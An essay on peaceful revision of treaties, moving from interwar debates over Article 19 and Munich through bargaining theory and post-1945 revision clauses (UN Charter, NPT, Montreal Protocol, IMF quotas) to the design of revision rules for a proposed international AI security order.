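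Imlay finds that neither man had a workable answer, and this is hard to dispute. Borchard wanted the great powers to settle matters in conference, as he believed they had before 1914. But by his own account, status quo powers would not volunteer concessions and revisionist states would not wait for ever. He ended up defending Neville Chamberlain's appeasement, while admitting privately in 1938 that it was too little and too late. Wright wrote about "peace engineering" and "dynamic equilibrium", which a much stronger League would manage. His conditions also left the holder of disputed land with the veto it already had under Article 19.

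Borchard gave the better diagnosis of the 1920s, when France and its allies were strong and refused to make concessions. Wright's advice was sounder by 1938, because concessions to Hitler without any means of stopping him made him stronger. But Wright put security before revision, as French governments had done since 1919, and his approach shared the defect of theirs, which was that the states that benefited from the settlement had little reason to revise it once they felt secure.

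### Carr, bargaining and Munich

E. H. Carr left the British Foreign Office in 1936 to take the Woodrow Wilson chair of international politics at Aberystwyth. In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) he agreed with Dunn that legal procedures could not bring about peaceful change, but he thought the means for it could develop out of bargaining. His chapter on the subject, reprinted as *Peaceful Change* (Carr 2016), begins with Edmund Burke's remark that a state "without the means of some change" cannot preserve itself.

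Carr's model was the history of industrial disputes. Employers had once treated strikes as a crime and refused to negotiate. Workers struck anyway, and employers learned that concessions did them less harm than constant conflict. In time both sides came to prefer regular negotiation, and sometimes arbitration, because each knew roughly what the other could do if talks failed. This happened without a court first declaring what a fair wage was. Carr hoped that status quo powers and revisionist states might go through the same stages, from threats of force to a settled habit of negotiation.

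He thought a lasting bargain needed not only power but also some shared idea of what was reasonable and a willingness on the stronger side to give something up. He blamed the winners of 1919 for offering Germany so little while it was weak. By the time Germany was strong enough to demand concessions, he argued, its leaders no longer believed in appeals to justice.

In the first edition, Carr called the negotiations that led to Munich the nearest thing in recent years to the settlement of a major dispute by peaceful change. He thought they met both of his conditions, because Germany had become stronger and the four powers accepted national self-determination, a principle that supported Germany's claim to the Sudetenland. If Czechoslovakia was bound to lose the territory, he thought it better to lose it by negotiation than in a war.

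Carr's *The Twenty Years' Crisis* was in proof when Germany invaded Poland. *EH Carr's The Twenty Years' Crisis*, an essay from the London School of Economics, identifies appeasement as the book's chief policy recommendation and points out that Britain had dropped that policy towards Germany well before publication. Carr cut the favourable passages on Munich from the second edition in 1946. In the preface he understated this change, saying he had removed a few passages on controversies that time had overtaken. According to Fox (1985), in *E. H. Carr and political realism*, Carr described the whole book as "already a period piece", though teachers went on assigning it for decades.

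Carr kept the comparison with industrial disputes, but Munich exposed a flaw in it. An employer who grants a pay rise keeps control of the factory and is still protected from violence by the state, whereas Czechoslovakia gave up its fortifications and had nobody to protect it. Carr could have replied that Hitler's breach of the bargain did not discredit bargaining in general. But a theory of peaceful change needs some way to distinguish a claimant who will stop from one who will not, and Carr gave readers very little help with that. His account is still the decade's best description of how revision usually happened.

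### Whether the question was worth asking

By 1944 American lawyers were drafting principles for the post-war world, but they said only that states might need "orderly procedures" for readjustment. Dunn, whom they had invited to comment, called peaceful change "an old friend" and declared it insoluble in a world of sovereign states. Imlay argues that the failure of the debate helped turn Hans Morgenthau, a German émigré lawyer, from international law to the study of power. Morgenthau's *Politics among Nations* (1948) became a founding text of American realism, the school that explains world politics mainly by competition for power.

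Kristensen's *Peaceful Change after the World Wars* (2021) cautions against attributing this only to flaws in the ideas. The great powers of the Cold War wanted to stabilise the order, and Munich had given peaceful change a bad reputation. Decolonisation then altered the problem. The largest transfer of territory in modern history went to the inhabitants of the colonies. The Paris conference had added this solution to its list at the last minute.

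Imlay doubts that peaceful change is a useful question even now, because he thinks it sets the standard for success too high. If scholars judge an international order by whether it can be revised by consent, every order will fail, and they will conclude, as Dunn did, that only power matters. This is a strong objection to the question Jessup and his colleagues were asking by 1935, but a weaker one to their original, narrower question of which terms of which treaty the parties could be brought to change. Governments, usually without consulting the theorists, had answered that question several times since 1923.

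## When a revision clause can be trusted: bargaining theory and practice since 1945

Frederick Dunn argued in 1937 that states which rely on their own strength will refuse concessions that weaken them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon worked out more exactly when a government would have good reason to refuse. He reasons that war destroys things both sides value, so there should almost always be some division that each would prefer to fighting. Governments sometimes miss it because they bluff about their strength or resolve. At other times both can see the bargain but cannot agree to it, because they do not trust each other to keep it once power shifts. This second obstacle, called the commitment problem, is the main reason a fair hearing is not enough to make treaty revision work.

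### A bargain that both sides want and one refuses

Suppose a treaty divides a prize worth 1 a year, such as the revenue of a disputed province. The rising power gets 0.2 and the status quo power 0.8. If they fought, the winner would take everything, but the war would cost each side the equivalent of 0.1 a year. When they signed, the rising power had a 0.3 chance of winning. War was therefore worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, the same as its share under the treaty, so it had no reason to fight.

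The rising power's chance of winning then increases to 0.6, so war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the status quo power. The rising power would now rather fight than keep its old share of 0.2, but any share for it between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both states. At 0.6, each gets 0.1 more than it would by fighting. The range is 0.2 wide because the two states together save 0.2 in war costs by agreeing. Theorists call the amount saved the bargaining surplus.

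If nothing else changed, the two governments would only have to agree on a share. But the rising power's new share might include a fortified ridge that raises its chance of winning a war to 0.8. War would then be worth 0.7 to the rising power and 0.1 to the status quo power, so the acceptable range for the rising power's share would move up to between 0.7 and 0.9. If the status quo power concedes a 0.6 share this year, it keeps 0.4, but next year the rising power can demand 0.8, leaving it 0.2 from then on. If it fights now, it can expect 0.3 a year. Compared with fighting, conceding would leave it 0.1 better off in the first year and 0.1 worse off in every later year, so it will refuse unless it values the first year as much as all later years combined.

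Both governments would prefer a permanent division at 0.6 to a war, and the rising power may sincerely offer one. But the declining state has little reason to trust the offer, because once the rising power holds the ridge, it would get more from war than from 0.6. Fearon stresses that this distrust does not come from doubts about anyone's motives. In his account, the declining state attacks because it "fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an invasion.

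Refusal is not certain in this example. If the status quo power could count on its rival to ask for only 0.7 next time, it would still have 0.3 a year and would lose nothing by conceding. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general rule. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts between one round and the next by more than the bargaining surplus. For governments that care a great deal about the future, and with war costs counted as they are here, the condition is:

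increase in the rising power's chance of winning > sum of the two sides' war costs

The rise from 0.6 to 0.8 exactly equals the surplus of 0.2, so a peaceful outcome is just possible. A rise to 0.85 would exceed the surplus. The status quo power could then keep at most 0.25 after the rise, and even a very moderate rival could not reassure it. The earlier rise from 0.3 to 0.6 also exceeded the surplus. A status quo power that foresaw it would have had reason to attack at once, when war was worth 0.6 to it, because it could get at most 0.5 afterwards.

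Territory is hard to bargain over because it is often both the object in dispute and a source of strength. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this alone need not cause war. If small concessions produce only small changes in strength, the weaker side concedes a little at a time because each concession is better for it than fighting. The process may end in a stable balance or, if each gain of territory adds a great deal of strength, with one state almost disappearing.

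War becomes possible when a small concession causes a jump in the recipient's military strength, as may happen when a border moves across a river or a mountain range. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can be enough if governments care sufficiently about the future. Powell thinks this exaggerates the danger, because in the model the losses from war are trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, he calculates that the recipient's chance of winning must jump by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) for war to become possible. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the minimum jump is 0.25.

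Some territory is also hard to concede in small pieces. A wide German land link across the Polish Corridor would have cut Poland off from the sea, even if Germany had claimed little else. Governments may also have taught their voters that a province cannot be divided.

Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin a few small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns did not believe he would stop there, and the result was a war that both sides would have liked to avoid. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia, which gave up territory in 1938 and soon lost the rest.

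The numbers show why Dunn's argument fits frontiers and armaments better than money or trade. But the model greatly simplifies by treating each state as one calculating person and assuming that both know the odds of winning, which the French and German governments plainly did not. Some wars also start because no bargain would satisfy both sides. Powell quotes Lord Halifax, the British foreign secretary, who wrote in August 1939 that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". A better promise from Hitler would not have made such a demand acceptable.

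### What a clause has to supply

A clause that only brings the parties to a conference can help them settle on 0.6, but the status quo power also needs some assurance about the next demand. Outside powers might guarantee its remaining land, so that the rising power's chance of winning stays at 0.6 even after it gains the ridge. The acceptable range would then remain between 0.5 and 0.7, and the bargain could last. Sanctions for reopening the bargain by force might also make it last. A penalty worth 0.1 a year would lower the value of war to the rising power from 0.7 to 0.6, which is no more than it already has.

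The parties can also bargain over the source of the shift. They might demilitarise the ridge, transfer it in stages, or leave it with its current holder and pay the rising power compensation. Fearon points out that a rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength, since this removes its neighbour's reason to attack first. He compares this to the old European practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

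The rising power has the opposite worry, that the status quo power will hold 0.8 for ever. Fearon conjectures that if both sides must agree to any change, a division will last as long as neither would fight to alter it. This is damaging for Article 19, because under strict unanimity a request could succeed only if the holder already had a reason to give way, and it would usually have had that reason without the Assembly. A revision clause adds something only if it allows a decision against the state that benefits from the existing terms, or makes that state worse off if nothing is agreed. But a state that others can outvote needs better protection for what it keeps, as Lord Robert Cecil had recognised in 1919.

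A time limit can give a dissatisfied state leverage without any vote. The American political scientist Barbara Koremenos explained why in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Governments often cannot tell when they sign a treaty how its benefits will be divided. If the treaty runs for a fixed term, they can watch the results and then renegotiate, and the state that did badly does not have to persuade anyone to reopen the subject. A short term means frequent, costly negotiations, while a long one can leave an unlucky state with bad terms for decades. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), she tested this kind of reasoning on a random sample of 234 agreements and found that governments tended to limit a treaty's duration when they were uncertain about the future.

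Earlier theorists had thought that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with one another for a long time, because a cheat has more to lose. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) agrees that this helps with enforcement, but argues that it can also prevent states from reaching agreement, because governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. A revision date lowers the stakes of the first bargain. When power is shifting, however, the status quo power will want that date to be as late as possible.

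Another device is the escape clause, which lets a government temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the treaty. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), by Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, argues that ministers will accept deeper tariff cuts if they can escape in an emergency, because they cannot foresee which industry will demand protection next. Escape must carry a penalty, or they would use it constantly. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 contained such a clause, coincidentally also numbered Article XIX. A country that used it to restrict imports had to consult its trading partners, who could withdraw equivalent concessions if they were not satisfied.

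In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the American lawyer Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties since 1945, far more than most lawyers would have guessed. He argued that exit clauses encourage states to join and to accept stricter obligations, and that a threat to leave can win a member changes that it could not get by asking. Exit clauses also let a state enjoy a treaty's early benefits and leave when its own obligations fall due, which is why many treaties require a period of notice or a minimum period of membership.

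These devices work best where states can undo what they have done, as when a government cuts a tariff and raises it again the next year. Territory is harder to recover once another country's army holds it.

Governments have written many revision clauses since 1945. In those below, the number of states needed to block a change ranges from one to a large minority.

| Clause | Who can block a change | What has changed |
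|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 14 | More than a third of the Assembly, or a party that ignores its advice | Recommendations on Palestine and Italy's former colonies, among others |
| UN Charter, Article 109 | Any permanent member of the Security Council, at ratification | No review conference has met |
| Vienna Convention, Article 62 | The other party, unless a court has jurisdiction | A few treaty obligations, but no boundaries |
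| Non-Proliferation Treaty, amendment | Any of the five nuclear-weapon states, or any party on the inspection agency's board | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, review | By custom, any party | No agreed final document since 2010 |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | More than a third of those voting, or half of either the developed or the developing countries voting | Several faster timetables |
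| IMF quotas | The United States | Voting shares, in 2016 |

### The United Nations Charter

The founders of the United Nations argued about Article 19 again at San Francisco in the spring of 1945. Bolivia and other governments wanted the General Assembly to have an express power to recommend treaty revision, and Chile was again among the opponents. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican in the American delegation, liked the idea, partly because he disliked what the great powers had agreed about Poland at Yalta. The Soviet government objected that the defeated states would use this power against the peace terms.

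In the compromise, which became Article 14, the drafters kept a version of the power by not mentioning treaties. The Assembly may recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, "regardless of origin", that it considers likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. Vandenberg maintained that these words covered situations created by treaties.

Article 14 of the UN Charter improved on Article 19 in some ways. A claimant does not have to prove that a treaty is inapplicable or that world peace is in danger. The Assembly decides important questions by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, so the state that benefits from a treaty has no veto. But the Assembly cannot make a recommendation while the Security Council is dealing with the matter, unless the Council asks for one. States also do not have to follow the Assembly's recommendations.

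The last limitation proved the most serious. In November 1947 the Assembly recommended the partition of Palestine by 33 votes to 13. The Arab governments rejected the plan, nobody provided troops to enforce it, and war settled the borders. Two years later the Assembly recommended independence for Libya and, after ten years of Italian administration, for Italian Somaliland. Both became independent slightly ahead of schedule.

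Prior consent largely explains the difference. Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in the peace treaty with Italy to accept the UN General Assembly's recommendation on Italy's colonies if they could not agree within a year. Italy had already given up its title. An advisory procedure can therefore settle a territorial question if the states that matter agree to accept the result before they know it, but governments will rarely do this for land they regard as their own.

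Article 109 provides for a conference to review the Charter. The great powers offered it at San Francisco to smaller states that disliked the permanent members' veto in the Security Council. If no conference had met by the Assembly's tenth annual session, the question would go on the agenda automatically. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", but no conference has been held. Two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members, would have to ratify any changes, so a conference could not remove the veto unless all five agreed.

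The ordinary amendment procedure includes the same veto, but governments have used it successfully. In December 1963 the Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against and Britain and the United States abstained, yet all four ratified the amendment by 1965. By then there were too many new African and Asian members to offend lightly, and the additional seats carried no veto, so the permanent members did not have to share that power.

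### Changed circumstances and Bolivia's return to court

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 codified *rebus sic stantibus*. Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it and the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent. The change must also radically transform the obligations "still to be performed". This last condition supports Chile's old argument that a treaty is safe from revision once the parties have carried it out.

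No state can use Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties against a treaty that establishes a boundary. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the article, explained that the rule might otherwise become a source of dangerous friction instead of an instrument of peaceful change. The fear was sensible, and the bargaining models give it some support, since legal claims are most likely to shift power when they concern borders. But the exception also excluded the kind of grievance that had mattered most to Germany, Hungary and Bolivia.

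The convention partly provides the judge that the old doctrine lacked. A state that wants to escape a treaty must notify the other parties and normally wait three months. If one objects and they cannot settle the matter within a year, either side can start conciliation. The conciliators' report is not binding, so the other party can still refuse unless both have accepted the jurisdiction of a court.

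Judges have interpreted the doctrine strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice decided a dispute between Hungary and Slovakia over a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary argued that the end of communism, the project's declining economic value and new knowledge about the environment had fundamentally changed the circumstances. The Court found that these changes had not radically transformed the remaining obligations, and that the treaty was still in force. The European Court of Justice was more accommodating in 1998, when it upheld the suspension of European trade concessions to Yugoslavia after the country broke up in war.

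Bolivia could not use Article 62 against its 1904 treaty with Chile, because the treaty drew a boundary. When it sued Chile in 2013, almost a century after its appeal to the League, it argued that Chile had bound itself through later promises to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the sea. It did not challenge the treaty itself. Its evidence included diplomatic notes from June 1950 and talks in the 1970s, when Chile had been willing to give Bolivia a corridor along the Peruvian border in exchange for land. Peru, whose consent was necessary under the protocol of 1929, proposed that the three countries share sovereignty over part of the area. Chile declined, and Bolivia broke off relations in 1978.

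In October 2018 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 3 that Chile had never undertaken a legal obligation to negotiate. It examined the notes, declarations and resolutions one by one and found only a willingness to talk. The judges added that both governments remained free to continue their dialogue. Chile can therefore still block a change on its own, and the boundary has not moved.

The ruling disappointed Bolivia and gave Chile a judgment to cite if Bolivia raises the subject again. But if courts turned friendly offers into permanent obligations, status quo powers would stop making them. Even a victory would have given Bolivia only the right to negotiate in good faith, since the Court had said in 2015 that it could not decide the result of any talks in advance. That would have been roughly what Bolivia had wanted from the League, backed by a stronger legal duty.

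### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT, is deliberately unequal. The five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 can keep their arsenals, while every other party promises never to acquire one. In return, they receive access to civil nuclear technology and a promise of good-faith negotiations on disarmament. The settlement of 1919 had included a similar promise about German disarmament.

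Amending the NPT is close to impossible. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party on the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections. With 191 parties, a proposal would need at least 96 votes, and any one of those governments whose approval is required could still block it.

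The states without nuclear weapons once had a better source of leverage. In the 1960s West Germany and Italy objected to permanently giving up the nuclear option under an untried bargain, and Koremenos uses the negotiations to illustrate her theory of limited duration. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a majority would decide whether to extend it for a further period or indefinitely. In May 1995 the parties made it permanent, so the nuclear-weapon states no longer needed the other parties' votes to keep it in force. In exchange, the states without nuclear weapons obtained stronger reviews, a list of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

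Only a review conference every five years remains, and by custom it tries to agree on a final document by consensus. The eleventh conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without one, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the last draft forward for adoption because he knew that the delegates did not agree. The main obstacle was the American delegation's insistence on a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and also wanted the text to condemn the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

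Even without that quarrel, the document would have changed little. The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. They did not get everything they wanted, since most delegates resisted American efforts to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists other passages that negotiators removed or weakened after the first draft, including the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. The states that had given up their leverage in 1995 could not keep the original wording.

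The United States then proposed adopting only the section on improving the review process. Under the draft, the next conference would have held an organised discussion of the nuclear-weapon states' own reports, a modest step towards making those states explain themselves. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) records that Russia, China and Iran blocked a decision on this as well. China objected to separating one part from the package. The next conference will meet in 2031.

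A dissatisfied state can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it does not need their permission. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, complaining of military exercises and a demand to inspect two suspect sites. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), talks with the United States led it to suspend the notice on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The following year the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors for North Korea. Helfer's theory would predict this kind of private bargain, which no review conference could have granted. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

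Iran has also been using its cooperation as leverage. It stopped giving inspectors access to bombed sites after the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Iran's reply that it would accept inspections again only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement. By late November its parliament had several withdrawal bills ready and was waiting for the country's leaders to decide, according to the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Iran would be only the second state to leave, the newspaper Izvestia noted in September.

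The NPT is unequal and hard to amend, but almost every state except India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, has stayed in it for decades. Some members rely on American protection. Many never wanted a bomb and chiefly value their neighbours' promise not to build one. Those that have considered leaving have also had to weigh the risk of sanctions or harsher measures. The NPT is therefore good evidence that a treaty can last without a working revision clause. It gives less reason to expect that members will stay if they come to see the terms as a danger to themselves, since they can leave but have no realistic way to change the terms.

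### Majority rule for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a revision procedure that works. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the parties at least every four years. The parties can then "adjust" the timetable for any chemical already on the list. They must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, so a government that cannot accept it has to leave the protocol. It normally takes effect about six months after formal notification.

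In 1987 the parties agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the century. New evidence soon showed that this would not be enough. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 the developed countries brought their own deadline forward to the start of 1996. The parties have made such adjustments by consensus, without needing to vote, but the possibility of a vote may still have mattered, since a government that objected alone knew that the others could go ahead.

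The double majority was itself a revision. The original text required the states in a majority to account for at least half of total consumption as well, which favoured the largest users. In 1990 the parties agreed to replace this condition with a requirement for majorities in both groups. They also created a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes, in addition to the ten extra years those countries already had to comply. China and India then joined. Their use of these chemicals was rising, but they now had a way to block future demands and money to meet the present ones, which gave them reasons to accept a system in which others might outvote them.

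Governments did not accept majority rule for adding new groups of chemicals, which requires a formal amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. They used this slower method in 2016 for hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced the older gases but warm the climate. The majority can therefore change the pace of an obligation that a state has already accepted, but cannot impose a different obligation.

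The voting rule operated under favourable conditions. Giving up an aerosol propellant gave neighbouring states no military advantage, so a concession on one timetable did not weaken a government's position in the next round. Large chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and trade restrictions made it expensive to stay outside. The protocol shows that states will accept binding revision by majority when losing a vote would do them little harm, but it is much weaker evidence of what they would accept on weapons or frontiers.

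### The long wait for IMF reform

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial difficulty. Each member's quota determines what it pays in and most of its voting power. The Fund must review quotas at least every five years, so a rising economic power does not have to prove that the old shares have become inapplicable. But any change requires 85 per cent of the votes, and the United States can block one alone because it has more than 15 per cent.

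By 2010 China had the world's second-largest economy and about 4 per cent of IMF quotas. That December the Fund's governors agreed to double total quotas and to shift more than six percentage points of quota share to emerging and developing countries. China's share would rise to about 6.4 per cent, behind only the United States and Japan. The governors hoped to complete the reform by the autumn of 2012, but it included an amendment to the Fund's constitution, which needed American consent. Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the new quotas took effect early in 2016.

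The obstruction was odd because the Obama administration had helped negotiate the reform and supported it, and the United States would keep its veto. No great American interest was at stake, but Congress had little reason to hurry. The commitment problem does not explain a delay like this. A revision clause can also fail because the government that makes a promise cannot get its own legislature to approve it, as Woodrow Wilson discovered in 1919.

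While they waited, the rising powers built alternatives. In 2014 Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa founded a development bank and a shared emergency currency reserve. China also led the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, partly blamed Congress for the new Asian bank. He was probably right, although China had its own reasons to finance roads and ports in Asia and might have gone ahead even if it had been given a few more votes at the IMF.

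None of these states left the IMF. Under the original rules of their reserve arrangement, a member could draw only 30 per cent of its maximum without an IMF programme, so even the alternative depended heavily on the institution whose voting shares they thought unfair. In December 2023 the Fund's governors approved a further increase of 50 per cent in every quota, which would leave China's share unchanged.

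## Revision rules and rising powers in an international AI security order

An AI security order would be a set of international rules that limit dangerous AI development, or access to the means for it, with some way of checking compliance. No such order exists, but researchers have drafted treaties that would create one. The record of Article 19 suggests an argument about how to write them:

1. An AI security order would fix unequal rights to computing power or to advanced AI systems.
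2. The relative strength of the states in it would change.
3. States held to outdated terms would defect if they had no way of changing them.
4. A credible revision clause would reduce their reasons to defect.

This argument is an inference from the interwar history. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, published one of the fullest draft agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its precedents from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, but it also cites the Washington naval treaty of 1922 as evidence that governments have accepted limits below what they already had. Japan's later exit from the naval ratios is just as relevant to the proposal.

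### What exists in late 2026

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that neither can produce binding rules and that nobody is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

The limits that matter most in practice are American export controls on advanced AI chips, which Washington can change without any other government's consent. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries. The department's export bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule brings remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if a data centre will use them to supply "significant"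 computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The rule also affects countries that are not under an embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The American government justified these requirements by the risk that chips would be diverted. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An Indonesian company may therefore need a licence to equip a data centre in Jakarta when an American competitor in the same city does not.

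China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) through an agreement that 29 states signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among them, and Magliveras adds Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. Others, including Iran and Vietnam, signed later. In November China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect.

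WAICO deals only with civilian AI, and none of the functions that Magliveras lists involves limiting chips or inspecting anyone, so it is not a security order. Its members will try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. If all 38 states joined, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would then be enough. China therefore has no veto, though it will still have influence as founder and host. A dissatisfied member can leave on a year's notice.

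Speeches at the founding conference give some idea of how governments outside the leading group see their position, though speakers at such events rarely criticise the host. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the president of Kazakhstan, who thanked China for its leadership and thought WAICO could become a leading institution. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian group that includes China, Russia, India and Pakistan, has been more specific. In a text reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, its members call for respect for national sovereignty and for "a balance between development and security" in international AI regulation.

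These governments are asking for access to the technology and a say in the rules. None of these statements compares the chip controls to an imposed peace, so the parallel with the dissatisfied states of the 1920s is also an inference. Indonesia and Brazil, however, joined a Chinese organisation that promises wider access, and four months later they lost some of their access to American chips. The American government's stated reason was diversion, not their membership.

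### Whether the terms would be unequal

Formally, MIRI's draft applies the same rules to every country. Engineers measure the size of a training run, the process that creates an AI model, in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and allows smaller ones without approval. Anyone with a chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) must keep it in a monitored facility.

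Equal limits would have unequal effects because companies could keep using models they had already trained. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the draft would allow for a new model. American and Chinese companies own many such models and could refine them, within a lower limit. A country without such a model could never lawfully train one, though it could use those that others had made public. The Non-Proliferation Treaty drew a similar line between the nuclear-weapon states and all others.

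The draft openly gives states unequal power over decisions. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. Inspectors from both countries must be present at any medium-sized training run and approve it in writing, and either side can refuse. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need permission from both governments. States that don't join the agreement would lose all access to AI chips.

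Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities", and they are right that no agreement could work without the two countries. They also admit that the United States would give up its technological lead, so the strongest party would lose something too. The claim of unequal rights is therefore correct about votes and existing models, but weaker about future training.

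### Whether relative strength would shift

AI is improving much faster than armies did between the wars. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, with the later figure measured on a newer set of tasks.

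Fast progress does not change relative strength if everyone advances together. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The two figures measure different things, and neither covers unreleased models, so they do not prove that the gap has halved. The new American rule may widen the gap. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost all access to foreign data centres.

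It is therefore hard to say who the rising power would be, whereas in 1919 anyone could guess that Germany would recover. Barbara Koremenos argued of treaties in general that governments have more reason to accept a fixed term or a regular review when they do not know who will gain, because either side might need it. This favours agreeing on revision rules early, while it is still unclear who will rise.

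MIRI's proposal would also suppress much of the change, because it would ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips as well as large training runs. If the bans worked, the strongest countries would differ mainly in how many permitted chips they could afford. The argument applies more strongly to a looser agreement that capped each country's chips but let research continue.

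### Limits that loosen with age

A fixed limit on computation becomes less strict every year, because researchers find ways to get the same results from less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the amount needed after *t* years would be:

original amount ÷ 3*ᵗ*

A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 3.7 × 10²² after three years. After just over four years it would take less than 10²², and a company could train it without telling anyone. The research ban is meant to prevent this, but the authors concede that some progress may be impossible to stop.

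The peace treaties became harder to defend as circumstances changed, but the limit on the German army stayed at 100,000 men until Germany broke it. By contrast, if an AI treaty's numerical limit stayed the same for ten years, it would gradually stop limiting anything. States that want strict limits therefore need a revision procedure as much as states that want looser ones.

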